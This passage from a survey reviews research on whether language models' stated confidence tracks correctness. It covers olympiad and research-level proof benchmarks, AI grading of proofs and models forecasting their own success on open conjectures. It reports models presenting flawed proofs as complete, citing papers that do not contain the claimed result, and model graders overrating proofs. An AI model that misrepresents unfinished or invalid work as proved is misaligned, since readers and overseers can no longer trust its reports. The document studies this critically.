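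In four models answering without long reasoning, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. When the models chose from a scale of ten phrases, the difference in AUROC ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 across eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 0.13. Kumaran also computed token-probability confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, rescaled on a separate set of questions. This measure predicted the decision and correctness about equally well (median difference 0.02). It also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

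Stated confidence can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness and still measure the model's credence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 0.9, of which 90 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. It stands by every answer above 0.7 and withholds the rest. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the AUROC for correctness is only 0.7, because ten of the answers at 0.9 are wrong and 60 of those at 0.6 are right. This difference of 0.3 is larger than any that Kumaran found for the ten-phrase scale.

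Kumaran recognises this and ran a second test, in which he removed from stated confidence the part that token probabilities could predict. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict neither the decision nor correctness. It still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When he instead removed the influence of stated confidence from token probabilities, they still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

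The main finding held for four reasoning models, which wrote out their reasoning and saw it again when they made the decision. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median difference of 0.16. The datasets ranged from factual questions to the expert-level problems of Humanity's Last Exam, but none was specifically mathematical. The contrast with token probabilities was weaker for these models. Kumaran could compute the probabilities for only seven combinations, and in four of these stated confidence predicted correctness better than they did. He suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over the whole trace, so the probabilities at the final answer capture little of it.

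Kumaran also examined the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B. Just after the model answered, and before it was told that it would have to make a decision, a simple classifier could predict that decision from the activity with an AUROC of 0.94. A classifier for correctness reached only 0.66. Before the model answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared along with the answer. Shifting the activity in a direction specific to low stated confidence made the model withhold more answers. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) finds that the parts of a network that produce stated confidence respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

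### What a rise in stated confidence means

Kumaran calls stated confidence a readout of how ready the model is to commit, but it may also reflect the model's credence. A model that believes line 2 of the derivation will report high confidence in 1/4 and stand by it, though 1/4 is wrong. Its mistaken belief affects both the report and the decision without making the answer any more correct, which is the pattern Kumaran found in the remainder. His results can't distinguish a mistaken belief from a readiness to commit that is separate from belief. He allows for this, noting that a subjective estimate can count as confidence without being accurate.

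If stated confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.9 over a trace, the model is probably more likely to keep its answer. This inference goes slightly beyond Kumaran's data, which compare different answers rather than the same answer at different points in a trace. The model's credence may also have risen, but the answer is not necessarily 30 percentage points more likely to be correct. Showing that the rise moves confidence toward the truth requires comparing right and wrong answers.

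*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that models state before and after they attempt a question, using 1,800 samples in each subject. Confidence stated afterwards was generally better calibrated and better at predicting correctness. The largest improvements were in mathematics, where AUROC rose substantially. Working through a problem therefore gives a model some information about whether its answer is right, and its stated confidence partly reflects that information. However, as with Mei and colleagues' effort settings, the average can improve even as models become more confident in wrong answers.

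### Hesitant wording

Readers of a trace see more than the final number. They also see whether the model writes "clearly" or "hmm, maybe". In Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, the researchers test whether this wording matches the model's underlying confidence. For each step *s*, another language model rates how decisive the wording sounds, *D*(*s*), from 0 to 1. The researchers compare this with an estimate of the model's internal confidence, *C*(*s*):

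$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|$$

They estimate *C* in three ways. The first uses the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The second combines token probabilities with the model's internal activity and carries confidence over from earlier steps. The third regenerates the step ten times and counts how often the result agrees with the original.

On 933 AIME problems, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was right 63% of the time, and its wording had an average decisiveness of 0.83. QwQ-32B was right 87% of the time, but its wording was less decisive, at 0.75. Someone who judged these two models by their tone would therefore trust the less accurate one more. On Humanity's Last Exam, the smaller model was right only 6% of the time, but its average decisiveness was 0.68.

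To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. Their results on AIME were as follows.

| Model | Decisiveness of wording | Confidence from token probabilities | Confidence from token probabilities and internal activity | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 1,300 → 9,900 |
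| Qwen2.5-7B, before → after | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.96 → 0.87 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 900 → 9,600 |

Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making them less confident internally. This is true of Llama, but for Qwen, one of the two estimates of internal confidence fell by 9 points, although Qwen's wording changed more than twice as much. The models may have picked up the hesitant style of the traces they were trained on, in which case a "wait" in the text is weak evidence of doubt. That would also explain why stated confidence did not drop after such words in the experiments with images.

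The size of the mismatch is less certain than its existence, because it depends on how the researchers scale *C* to between 0 and 1. For the estimate based only on token probabilities, they divide the raw value by 8 and cap the result at 1, and a different divisor would give different values of *F*. Rank correlations avoid this problem. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but only 0.10 with agreement among regenerated steps. Some agreement between a step's wording and its token probabilities is expected, since both describe the same text. But a step's tone gave almost no indication of whether the model would write that step again.

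## Claims to have proved what was not proved

A model expresses confidence when it presents an argument as a finished proof, even if it gives no number and never writes "clearly". Mathematicians who doubt a step normally say so or call the work a partial result, so readers take a finished proof as a claim that every step holds. They tend to read a language model's proof the same way. But people who test models usually ask for a complete proof and not for the probability that it is valid. Without that probability, we can count how often these implicit claims are false, but we can't calculate an ECE or a Brier score.

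Most of the experiments discussed so far scored only final answers, and their results are weak evidence about proofs.

### Right answers from wrong arguments

Suppose a problem asks for all functions *f* on the real numbers that satisfy

$$f(x^2 - y^2) = x f(x) - y f(y).$$

A model tries *f*(*x*) = *kx*, finds that both sides of the equation equal *k*(*x*² − *y*²), and gives *f*(*x*) = *kx* as its answer. The answer is right, but the model has shown only that these functions work. It hasn't shown that no others do, which is the harder part of the problem.

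For *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), seven evaluators, all olympiad medallists or people with research training, read five models' solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlists. The shortlists from 2009 to 2023 contain 455 problems. DeepSeek R1 did best, with 3.8% of its solutions fully correct. For problems with a definite final answer, the evaluators also recorded whether that answer was right.

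| Model | Right final answer | Fully correct solution, among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The figures for o3-mini fit 29 problems with 14 right answers, two of them backed by a correct solution. On these numbers, 12 of the 27 invalid arguments also ended in the right answer. Let *v* be the share of attempts with a valid argument and *g* the share of invalid arguments that still reach the right answer. If a valid argument always gives the right answer, then

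$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{right answer}) = \frac{v}{v + (1-v)\,g}.$$

With *v* = 2/29 and *g* = 12/27, a right answer raises the probability that the argument is valid from 7% to 14%. If only 1% of the invalid arguments had ended in the right answer, the probability would have risen to 88%. A right answer is therefore weaker evidence of a valid proof when it is easier to find without one. The evidence is weakest for yes-or-no questions, and not much stronger for formulas that one can guess from a few small examples.

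These percentages come from small samples. At least three of the five models can't have had all 455 solutions graded. R1's 3.8%, for example, falls between 17 solutions out of 455 (3.7%) and 18 (4.0%). The percentages fit about 100 graded solutions per model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but R1's right answers far outnumbered its valid arguments.

### The 2025 USA olympiad

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model attempted every problem four times, for 264 attempts in all. Four graders with olympiad experience prepared a marking scheme for each problem, and two of them independently marked each problem's solutions out of 7, so a model could score up to 42 points per run.

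The best average score was 12.6, or 30%, and seven models scored below 5%. Those seven wrote 168 solutions, only one of which earned full marks. The higher scores are somewhat uncertain because the graders marked the four best models after the main round, when the solutions were no longer fully anonymous, and only one of the four, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was available before the problems became public.

The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues name two exceptions, both on the second problem, in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution. One attempt by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is harder to classify because, on a problem that asked for a proof, it wrote that the correct argument needed further investigation and then gave "Yes" as its final answer. Human contestants typically know whether they have solved a problem, according to Petrov and colleagues.

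The researchers also had three of the models grade all the solutions. Each model received the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of grading.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Human graders | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
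| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points where the human graders gave 0.9. This was not simply self-preference, because it was even more generous to QwQ. The best grader, o4-mini, still gave itself twice the score it deserved. Over all 11 models, it exceeded the human graders by an average of 8.5 points for OpenAI's four models and 2.8 points for the other seven. These models had a correct solution in front of them, which a model writing its own proof does not, so the results are a poor sign for their ability to judge a proof as they write it.

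### A proof about the wrong polynomial

One of the faulty proofs is Flash Thinking's attempt at the second problem, which is to prove that a polynomial *P* has a nonreal root. *P* has degree *n*, real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. For some fixed *k* smaller than *n*, every polynomial of the form *a<sub>k</sub>x<sup>k</sup>* + … + *a*<sub>0</sub> that divides *P* has at least one coefficient equal to zero.

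The model argued roughly as follows:

1. Suppose, for contradiction, that all the roots of *P* are real.
2. Choose the roots to be 1, 2, …, *n*, so that *P*(*x*) = *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)⋯(*x* − *n*).
3. The polynomial (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)⋯(*x* − *k*) divides *P*.
4. Its roots are all positive, so its coefficients alternate in sign and none of them is zero.
5. This contradicts the assumption about divisors, so *P* must have a nonreal root.

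The proof fails at step 2, which chooses the roots of *P* even though *P* is given. The remaining steps show only that one particular polynomial doesn't meet the problem's conditions.

Step 4 fails for a polynomial with roots −1, 1 and 2 when *k* = 2. The first two roots give the divisor (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1) = *x*² − 1, which has no *x* term. Another divisor, (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) = *x*² − 3*x* + 2, has no zero coefficients and would give the contradiction. A valid proof has to show that such a divisor exists whatever the real roots are, which is the hard part of the problem and is missing here.

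The faulty proof's algebra and conclusion are both correct, so a reader who checked only the calculations would miss the error. As in the Poincaré example, the model could reasonably be confident in the claim but not in its proof. It could expect the claim to be true because olympiads don't ask contestants to prove false statements.

Other failures are simpler. On the fifth problem, an earlier version of R1 ruled out a correct value because it calculated the sum of the fourth powers of the binomial coefficients $\binom{7}{i}$ as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016. These coefficients come in equal pairs, so the sum must be even, and the odd last digit was enough to show that the result was wrong.

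Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, sorted such failures into ten types. Flash Thinking's error is what they call over-generalization, drawing a universal conclusion from a few special cases. Other types include circular reasoning, using a theorem without establishing its conditions, and neglecting boundary cases, such as claiming that √*x* is differentiable on the whole interval from 0 to 1 without checking 0.

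Guo and colleagues tested ten models on 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level. R1 and o1 proved 14% of the statements, and two preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro proved about 59%. One of those versions also judged the answers, so the lead may partly reflect a preference for its own style, although its verdicts agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 240 answers. The researchers also told models which types of error to look for in their own work, but this did not solve the problem.

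### From olympiads to research problems

The USAMO scores were out of date within months. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that in July 2025 one of the company's general-purpose reasoning models scored 35 of 42 points on that year's IMO problems. OpenAI gives only the score, which doesn't show whether the model could identify which of its solutions were incomplete.

Mathematicians then began to test models on problems from their own research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, published ten questions and kept their own unpublished answers encrypted while anyone could try to solve the questions. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, followed with ten new problems and a formal test. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, most about questions that nobody had answered before.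 Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) describes the release and the first corrections. The table shows what is known about the claims in each case.

| | Put forward | Stood | Withdrawn or reversed | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, first batch (OpenAI's model) | Attempts at all 10 problems | At least 5 likely correct, by OpenAI's estimate | 1 | No problem without an attempt |
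| First Proof, second batch (four systems) | 39 submissions | At least one pass on 7 of 10 problems | None reported | At least 1 submission called itself partial |
| OpenAI's October release | 722 manuscripts | Unknown; about 42% of main results formally checked | 3 withdrawn, 14 revised | Unknown |

The organisers did not grade submissions in the first batch. Scientific American reported that experts began to question several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the official answers appeared. One was OpenAI's proof for problem 2. The company had considered it likely correct but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analyses.

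People were as responsible for that misjudgement as the model was. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented on them, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. People had therefore helped select the five proofs that the company still considered likely correct. The published attempts don't show the model's confidence in any of them.

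### The second batch

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves, without human help during the run. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written each one. They rated each submission as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as passes, so a proof could pass with a small gap if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without another review.

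One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Two others, one from a team led from ETH Zurich and Aarhus and one from UCLA, used the same model inside a harness, a program that calls a model many times and combines the results. The fourth, Princeton's Momus, was a harness around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, the best system got six or seven problems basically right, so even it submitted several solutions that failed or needed major repairs. The organisers had kept only problems that several leading models failed to solve within 30 minutes.

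The third problem shows how a system can claim too much. Nonnegative weights add up to 1, and each is included independently with probability *p*. The task is to find every *p* for which the included weights total at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights are. The inequality fails for three weights of 1/3 and *p* = 0.4, because the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two weights are included, and the probability of that is 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

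The mathematicians who set the problem suspect that the inequality holds for all *p* up to 1/3, but they had proved it only for *p* up to 10<sup>−46</sup>. The Zurich and Aarhus system passed with a partial result. It proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k* and, with an argument that the referees judged new, for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. The UCLA system correctly showed where the inequality fails, but the rest of its argument relied on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample. The system had presented the lemma as a consequence of published work that did not appear to contain it.

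The referees repeatedly saw submissions that covered routine steps in great detail but passed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. A long, careful-looking proof is therefore weak evidence that its central step is sound.

The first problem asks whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists. It does, but Momus tried to prove that it doesn't. On the second problem, Momus submitted a solution marked as partial. That label may not reflect the model's own assessment, because technical faults had corrupted parts of the run and the controlling program sometimes inserted disclaimers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had little opportunity to concede failure, because its prompt told it "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". It might have declined some problems under a different instruction.

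Human mathematicians also try to prove false statements. The mathematicians who contributed the seventh problem spent two or three hours trying to prove that certain spaces were 2-connected. When they couldn't, they looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. They treated their failure as evidence against the claim, which a system cannot do if it must return a complete proof.

### The 722 manuscripts

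OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts form 372 families, some with several proofs of the same result. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof and revised fourteen others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that some of the corrected manuscripts had errors that invalidated their conclusions.

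Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) have been withdrawn, but the true error rate could be higher, because nobody can have checked most of them closely in so short a time. If 36 of them (5%) had fatal errors and experts had carefully read one in ten, we would expect the experts to have found three or four. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that results without a formal check may have flaws.

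The release also doesn't show how often the model declined to claim a proof. Even if every manuscript addressed a different problem, about 3,300 problems led to nothing that OpenAI published. The model may have reported failure on most of these, or it may have written thousands of confident but invalid proofs that OpenAI discarded. Some may have had correct solutions of little interest. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports, but Sutherland regards this as unverified until others can use the model.

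### What a separate verifier adds

A verifier can read a proof without having already claimed that it is correct. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, which generates, verifies and corrects a solution in a loop, using web search to check theorems and references.

Verifiers can miss real errors and report flaws that are not there. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a different verifier on two proofs that Aletheia produced for the seventh problem of the first First Proof batch, one valid and one invalid. The invalid text contains two arguments. The first has a well-hidden error about multiplicity, and the second depends on the first. Before the test, the researchers removed the second argument and added an assumption that specialists in this area leave unstated,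 that the groups are linear. Without these changes, the verifier might have reported the unstated assumption as a flaw and missed the real error. The test therefore probably overstates how well this verifier would do on an unedited proof.

There is some evidence that even the model that wrote a proof can usefully check it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, gave 24 models logic problems in a simple formal language, so that a program could find the first real error in each proof. Models often wrote inferences that they rejected when shown them in isolation, so they evidently had some ability to recognise these errors but did not use it while writing. Many of the models were overconfident on a task that asked for missing steps and a confidence figure, so asking how sure they were would not have been a reliable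 way to get them to use this ability.

### What a Lean check adds

Lean is a programming language for proofs. An author states a theorem and writes its proof in Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. The check fails if the proof misses a case or relies on an unproved lemma, however convincing the surrounding text sounds. Lean would have rejected Flash Thinking's proof because it covered only one polynomial, while the theorem was about all of them.

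If a proof passes a formal check, the formal statement almost certainly follows from its assumptions. The main remaining doubt is whether that statement matches what its author intended. In a 2022 discussion among Lean users, a reader noticed that one of OpenAI's formalised problems had a typo, *f* instead of *g*. Polu (2022), who replied for the researchers, agreed that the typo had made the theorem much easier, though the proof was valid for the statement as written.

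In a simplified example, a problem defines *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *b* and *g*(*x*) = *bx* + *a*, with *a* ≠ *b*. If someone types *f* instead of *g* in the second definition, setting *x* = 0 gives *b* = *a*, which contradicts *a* ≠ *b*. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would accept a proof of the desired conclusion or of its opposite.

A formal proof can also fail to match the original problem by proving too little. Lean would accept a proof of the weighted-sum inequality for *p* = 1/*k*, but that would not answer the question for other values of *p*. Someone still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem. If that reader is 95% sure that they match, no one should be much more than 95% confident that the intended theorem has been proved.

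Lean also does not check the prose version of an argument. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains, in ordinary mathematical language, a Lean proof by the AI system Aristotle. The author considered the Lean proof trustworthy but not very readable. He wrote much of the explanation with ChatGPT and checked it by hand, but warned that it could still contain mistakes.

Lean also does not check whether a proof's ideas are original. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an internal version of its model Astra, each with a Lean proof that the model had written. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Willison (2026) also noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Ten verified proofs show that the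 model can prove difficult theorems, but not how often it falsely claims to have proved something.

### Why false claims become rarer

The number of false claims of proof can fall because a model writes better proofs, because it identifies and reports its failed attempts, or because someone else filters its output. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and at first presents every attempt as a proof.

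| | Valid proofs | False claims | Share of claims that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Better proofs, still claims everything | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Original proofs, 70% of invalid ones held back | 10 | 27 | 27% |
| Better proofs, 70% of invalid ones held back | 60 | 12 | 83% |

The last two rows are the same whether the model withholds its own proofs or a separate program or person does. Someone who sees only the published proofs can't tell these cases apart, and may wrongly credit the model with recognizing which of its proofs to withhold.

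The strongest evidence is for better proofs. In early 2025, most reasoning models could not reliably solve a single olympiad problem. In 2026, four systems together earned passing grades on seven of ten research problems, which a change in willingness to admit failure could not explain.

Outside filtering clearly reduces the false claims that reach the public. OpenAI selected its 722 manuscripts from the results of about 4,000 problems and had many of them checked in Lean. How much a harness helps is less clear. On the first three problems of the second batch, the Zurich and Aarhus system passed three times, while the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a harness passed twice each. The organisers conclude that harnesses can improve the mathematics, but at a substantial price. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's whole run cost $117, while the Zurich and Aarhus system cost $3,186 and the UCLA system $4,799.

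These tests show little sign of better self-assessment, though they offered little chance to observe it. The clearest admissions of failure remain o3's two attempts in 2025 and Momus's partial solution, which may be partly due to the technical faults. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. If the company also published what the model wrote about them, mathematicians could count the admissions of failure in the unfiltered results.

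## Forecasts and verdicts on open conjectures

A logical inductor assigns credences to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Open conjectures are the closest practical case for a language model, because there is no known answer for it to recall. A well-founded credence has to come from related results, mathematicians' opinions or the model's own calculations.

Such calculations can move a credence a long way. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) notes that a calculation may take a mathematician's confidence in a conjecture from 50% to 95%, even though its result was fixed in advance. It can also refute the conjecture outright. The mathematicians Angenent, Daskalopoulos and Sesum conjectured that the surface area of a convex body stays below 2 in every dimension, if one measures it with a certain weight that shrinks with distance from the origin. For a *d*-dimensional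 cube whose coordinates run from −*a* to *a*, this weighted area is

$$2d\,e^{-a^2/4}\,\mathrm{erf}(a/2)^{d-1},$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows. With the best choice of *a*, the formula gives about 1.69 for a square, 1.74 for an ordinary cube and 1.98 in eight dimensions. Someone who checked only whether each value was below 2 would grow more confident, while someone who noticed the trend would begin to doubt. In nine dimensions, *a* = 2.4 gives 2.01, so the conjecture is false.

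OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra refuted this conjecture with a cube while compiling a list of open problems. The list was for *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well the model could forecast its own success.

### A hundred forecasts in geometric analysis

On August 12, 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study shapes. The researchers had asked for problems that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or refuting, half of them little known and half moderately well known. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success between 0.50 and 0.99. It then worked on all 100 until September 1, using web search, computing tools and parallel copies of itself.

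Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, two from the model itself and six from other work. The other five had no usable true-or-false statement. The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems. Its average forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solved problems.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
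|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351. Assigning 0.5 to every problem would have given a Brier score of 0.25, and assigning the overall success rate to every problem would have given 0.093. Including the excluded problems, for a total of 100, lowers the ECE only slightly, to 0.494.

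The forecasts partly predicted which problems the model would solve. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75 included four of the nine successes. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are poor as probabilities but useful for ranking the problems.

The ranking result is much less certain than the overconfidence. One method solved two closely linked problems and another solved three linked problems, so the nine successes amount to about six independent ones. When the researchers resampled related problems together, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. They also do not report how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked longer on the problems it had rated highly, it would have solved more of them even if its ratings had no predictive value.

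### Problems that the model picked itself

The 51-point gap may overstate the model's overconfidence about open problems in general, because its own ratings determined which problems it attempted, and selecting the highest of many noisy estimates favours those that are too high. Suppose a model can solve 100 of 1,000 open problems. It rates 900 of them at 0.05 and the other 100 at 0.55, so its average rating is 0.10, the same as its success rate. If the ratings are pure noise, it will solve about ten of the 100 problems it rated at 0.55. Testing only those 100 would show a gap of 45 points, although the ratings are right on average over all 1,000.

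Selecting problems by their rating does not fully explain the errors in the forecasts, because a well-calibrated model would still solve 55% of the problems it rated at 0.55. The model's ratings above 0.5 were therefore badly wrong. The study included no problems with lower ratings, so the accuracy of those ratings is unknown.

The request for exactly 100 problems may also have inflated the ratings. If the model could identify only 20 problems with a real 50% chance of success, it would have had to overrate 80 others to fill the list. Nearly half of the 87 forecasts were below 0.60, and these averaged 0.525, as one would expect if the model had raised many ratings just enough to qualify. With those 87 problems on the list, the ECE could not have been lower than 0.397, because every forecast was at least 0.5 and only 10.3% of the problems ended in success.

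### The truth of a conjecture and the chance of settling it

None of these forecasts gives the model's credence in a conjecture. A proof and a counterexample both counted as success. If *q* is the credence that the conjecture is true, *a* the chance of proving it if it is true, and *b* the chance of refuting it if it is false, then

$$P(\text{solve}) = qa + (1-q)b.$$

With *a* = *b* = 0.3, the chance of success is 0.3 whether the model assigns the conjecture a probability near 1 or near 0. One of the nine successes refuted a conjectured bound for surfaces of constant mean curvature, and another proved an identity. The model's forecasts were 0.55 for the first and 0.85 for the second, but readers cannot tell from these whether it had rated a proof or a refutation as more likely.

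Three of the 78 failures were conjectures that other work settled after the forecasts. These conjectures could be settled, so the forecasts were wrong about the model's ability to settle them in the time it had.

The model's explanations suggest one source of its errors. According to Khaitan and colleagues, it repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a proof. Its highest forecast among the 87, 0.90, concerned the index of a minimal hypersurface (roughly, the number of independent deformations that reduce its area). The model reduced the problem to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. Another problem, which it rated at 0.85, reduced to determining the signs of two explicit quantities. In both cases, the model found a promising approach but overestimated its chance of completing the last part.

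### Verdicts after the work

By September 1, the model no longer claimed that it could solve most of the 87 problems. It claimed solutions to nine. If we treat a claimed solution as a confidence of 1 and the lack of one as 0, and if all nine solutions are correct, these verdicts have a Brier score of zero, compared with 0.351 for the forecasts. The nine solutions have formal proofs in Lean, although some assume geometric results that Lean's library does not yet contain.

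A large improvement is unsurprising, since a model that has finished working only has to recognise whether it has a proof. But it is unclear how much of this recognition came from the solver. A separate instance of the model had to check the hypotheses, calculations and scope of each claimed solution before the researchers accepted it, and Khaitan and colleagues do not report how many claims these checks ruled out.

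The number of solutions the model claimed could change the interpretation completely. Reviewers accepted 11 of its answers to the 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts, including two that exploited missing conditions. The published verdicts would be the same whether it had claimed 12 solutions and had one rejected, or claimed 60 and had 49 rejected. In the first case, it would have recognised almost all of its failures. In the second, it would have been about as overconfident after the work as before it.

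### Two hundred conjectures at random

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, avoided the problem of self-selected conjectures. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints into a dataset called OpenConjecture, drew 200 papers at random, and took one conjecture from each. Three OpenAI models attempted them in turn. Each later model received only the conjectures still unresolved, along with the earlier attempts.

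| Pass | Model | Attempted | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |

The models thus proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Unlike ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's prompt in the second First Proof batch, the first-pass instructions said that "unresolved" was an acceptable answer and that a proof with a gap was far worse. GPT-5.6 Sol answered "unresolved" for 59% of the conjectures. A model evidently admits failure often when it is allowed to, but someone would have to check GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining 82 answers to learn whether it should have done so more often.

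That check is weak here because each reviewer was a new instance of the same model, which may share the solver's misconceptions, and no specialist examined the results. The reviewers accepted 84% of the 125 proposed solutions, including all 17 from the third pass, and rejected about 20. The geometric-analysis study gives no such rejection count. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their numbers as rates of newly solved problems.

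Several of the conjectures were also no longer open. The first pass allowed web search, and the models found later preprints, or revised versions of the original ones, that had settled them. This also happens with older conjectures. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a search through 700 conjectures of Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Experts classified 13 as addressed, but for eight of these the solution was already in the literature. A model may therefore reach a correct verdict on an "open" conjecture by finding an existing answer rather than working one out.

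Jenne and colleagues also looked for signs that an unfinished attempt was close to success. The unresolved attempts contained proofs of a median of five to eight supporting statements, depending on the pass, which made a solution seem near. Yet neither the length of an attempt nor the number of statements in it predicted whether the next pass would succeed. Some of the apparent progress was also false. In one case, the third model reported that a central inequality in the second attempt did not hold. A reader or model that became more confident as these partial results accumulated would often have been mistaken.

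Forecasts made before any attempt did slightly better. An earlier GPT model had rated how viable a near-term solution to each conjecture was. The average rating was 0.34 for conjectures that later received a proposed proof and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, but the ratings of the two groups overlapped heavily. The ratings were not forecasts for a particular model and budget, so we cannot calculate their calibration.

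### Counterexamples to the wording

Many of the counterexamples refuted a conjecture as worded but probably not as intended. They included the trivial group, which has only one element, and a graph with a single vertex. The models often wrote that such an example refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated", then listed the conditions that would exclude it. Jenne and colleagues had models review the counterexamples. Of those from the first two passes, the reviewers attributed a significant share to imprecise wording and judged about 60% to be standard examples that a specialist would try first. Five of the six from the third pass required a less obvious construction.

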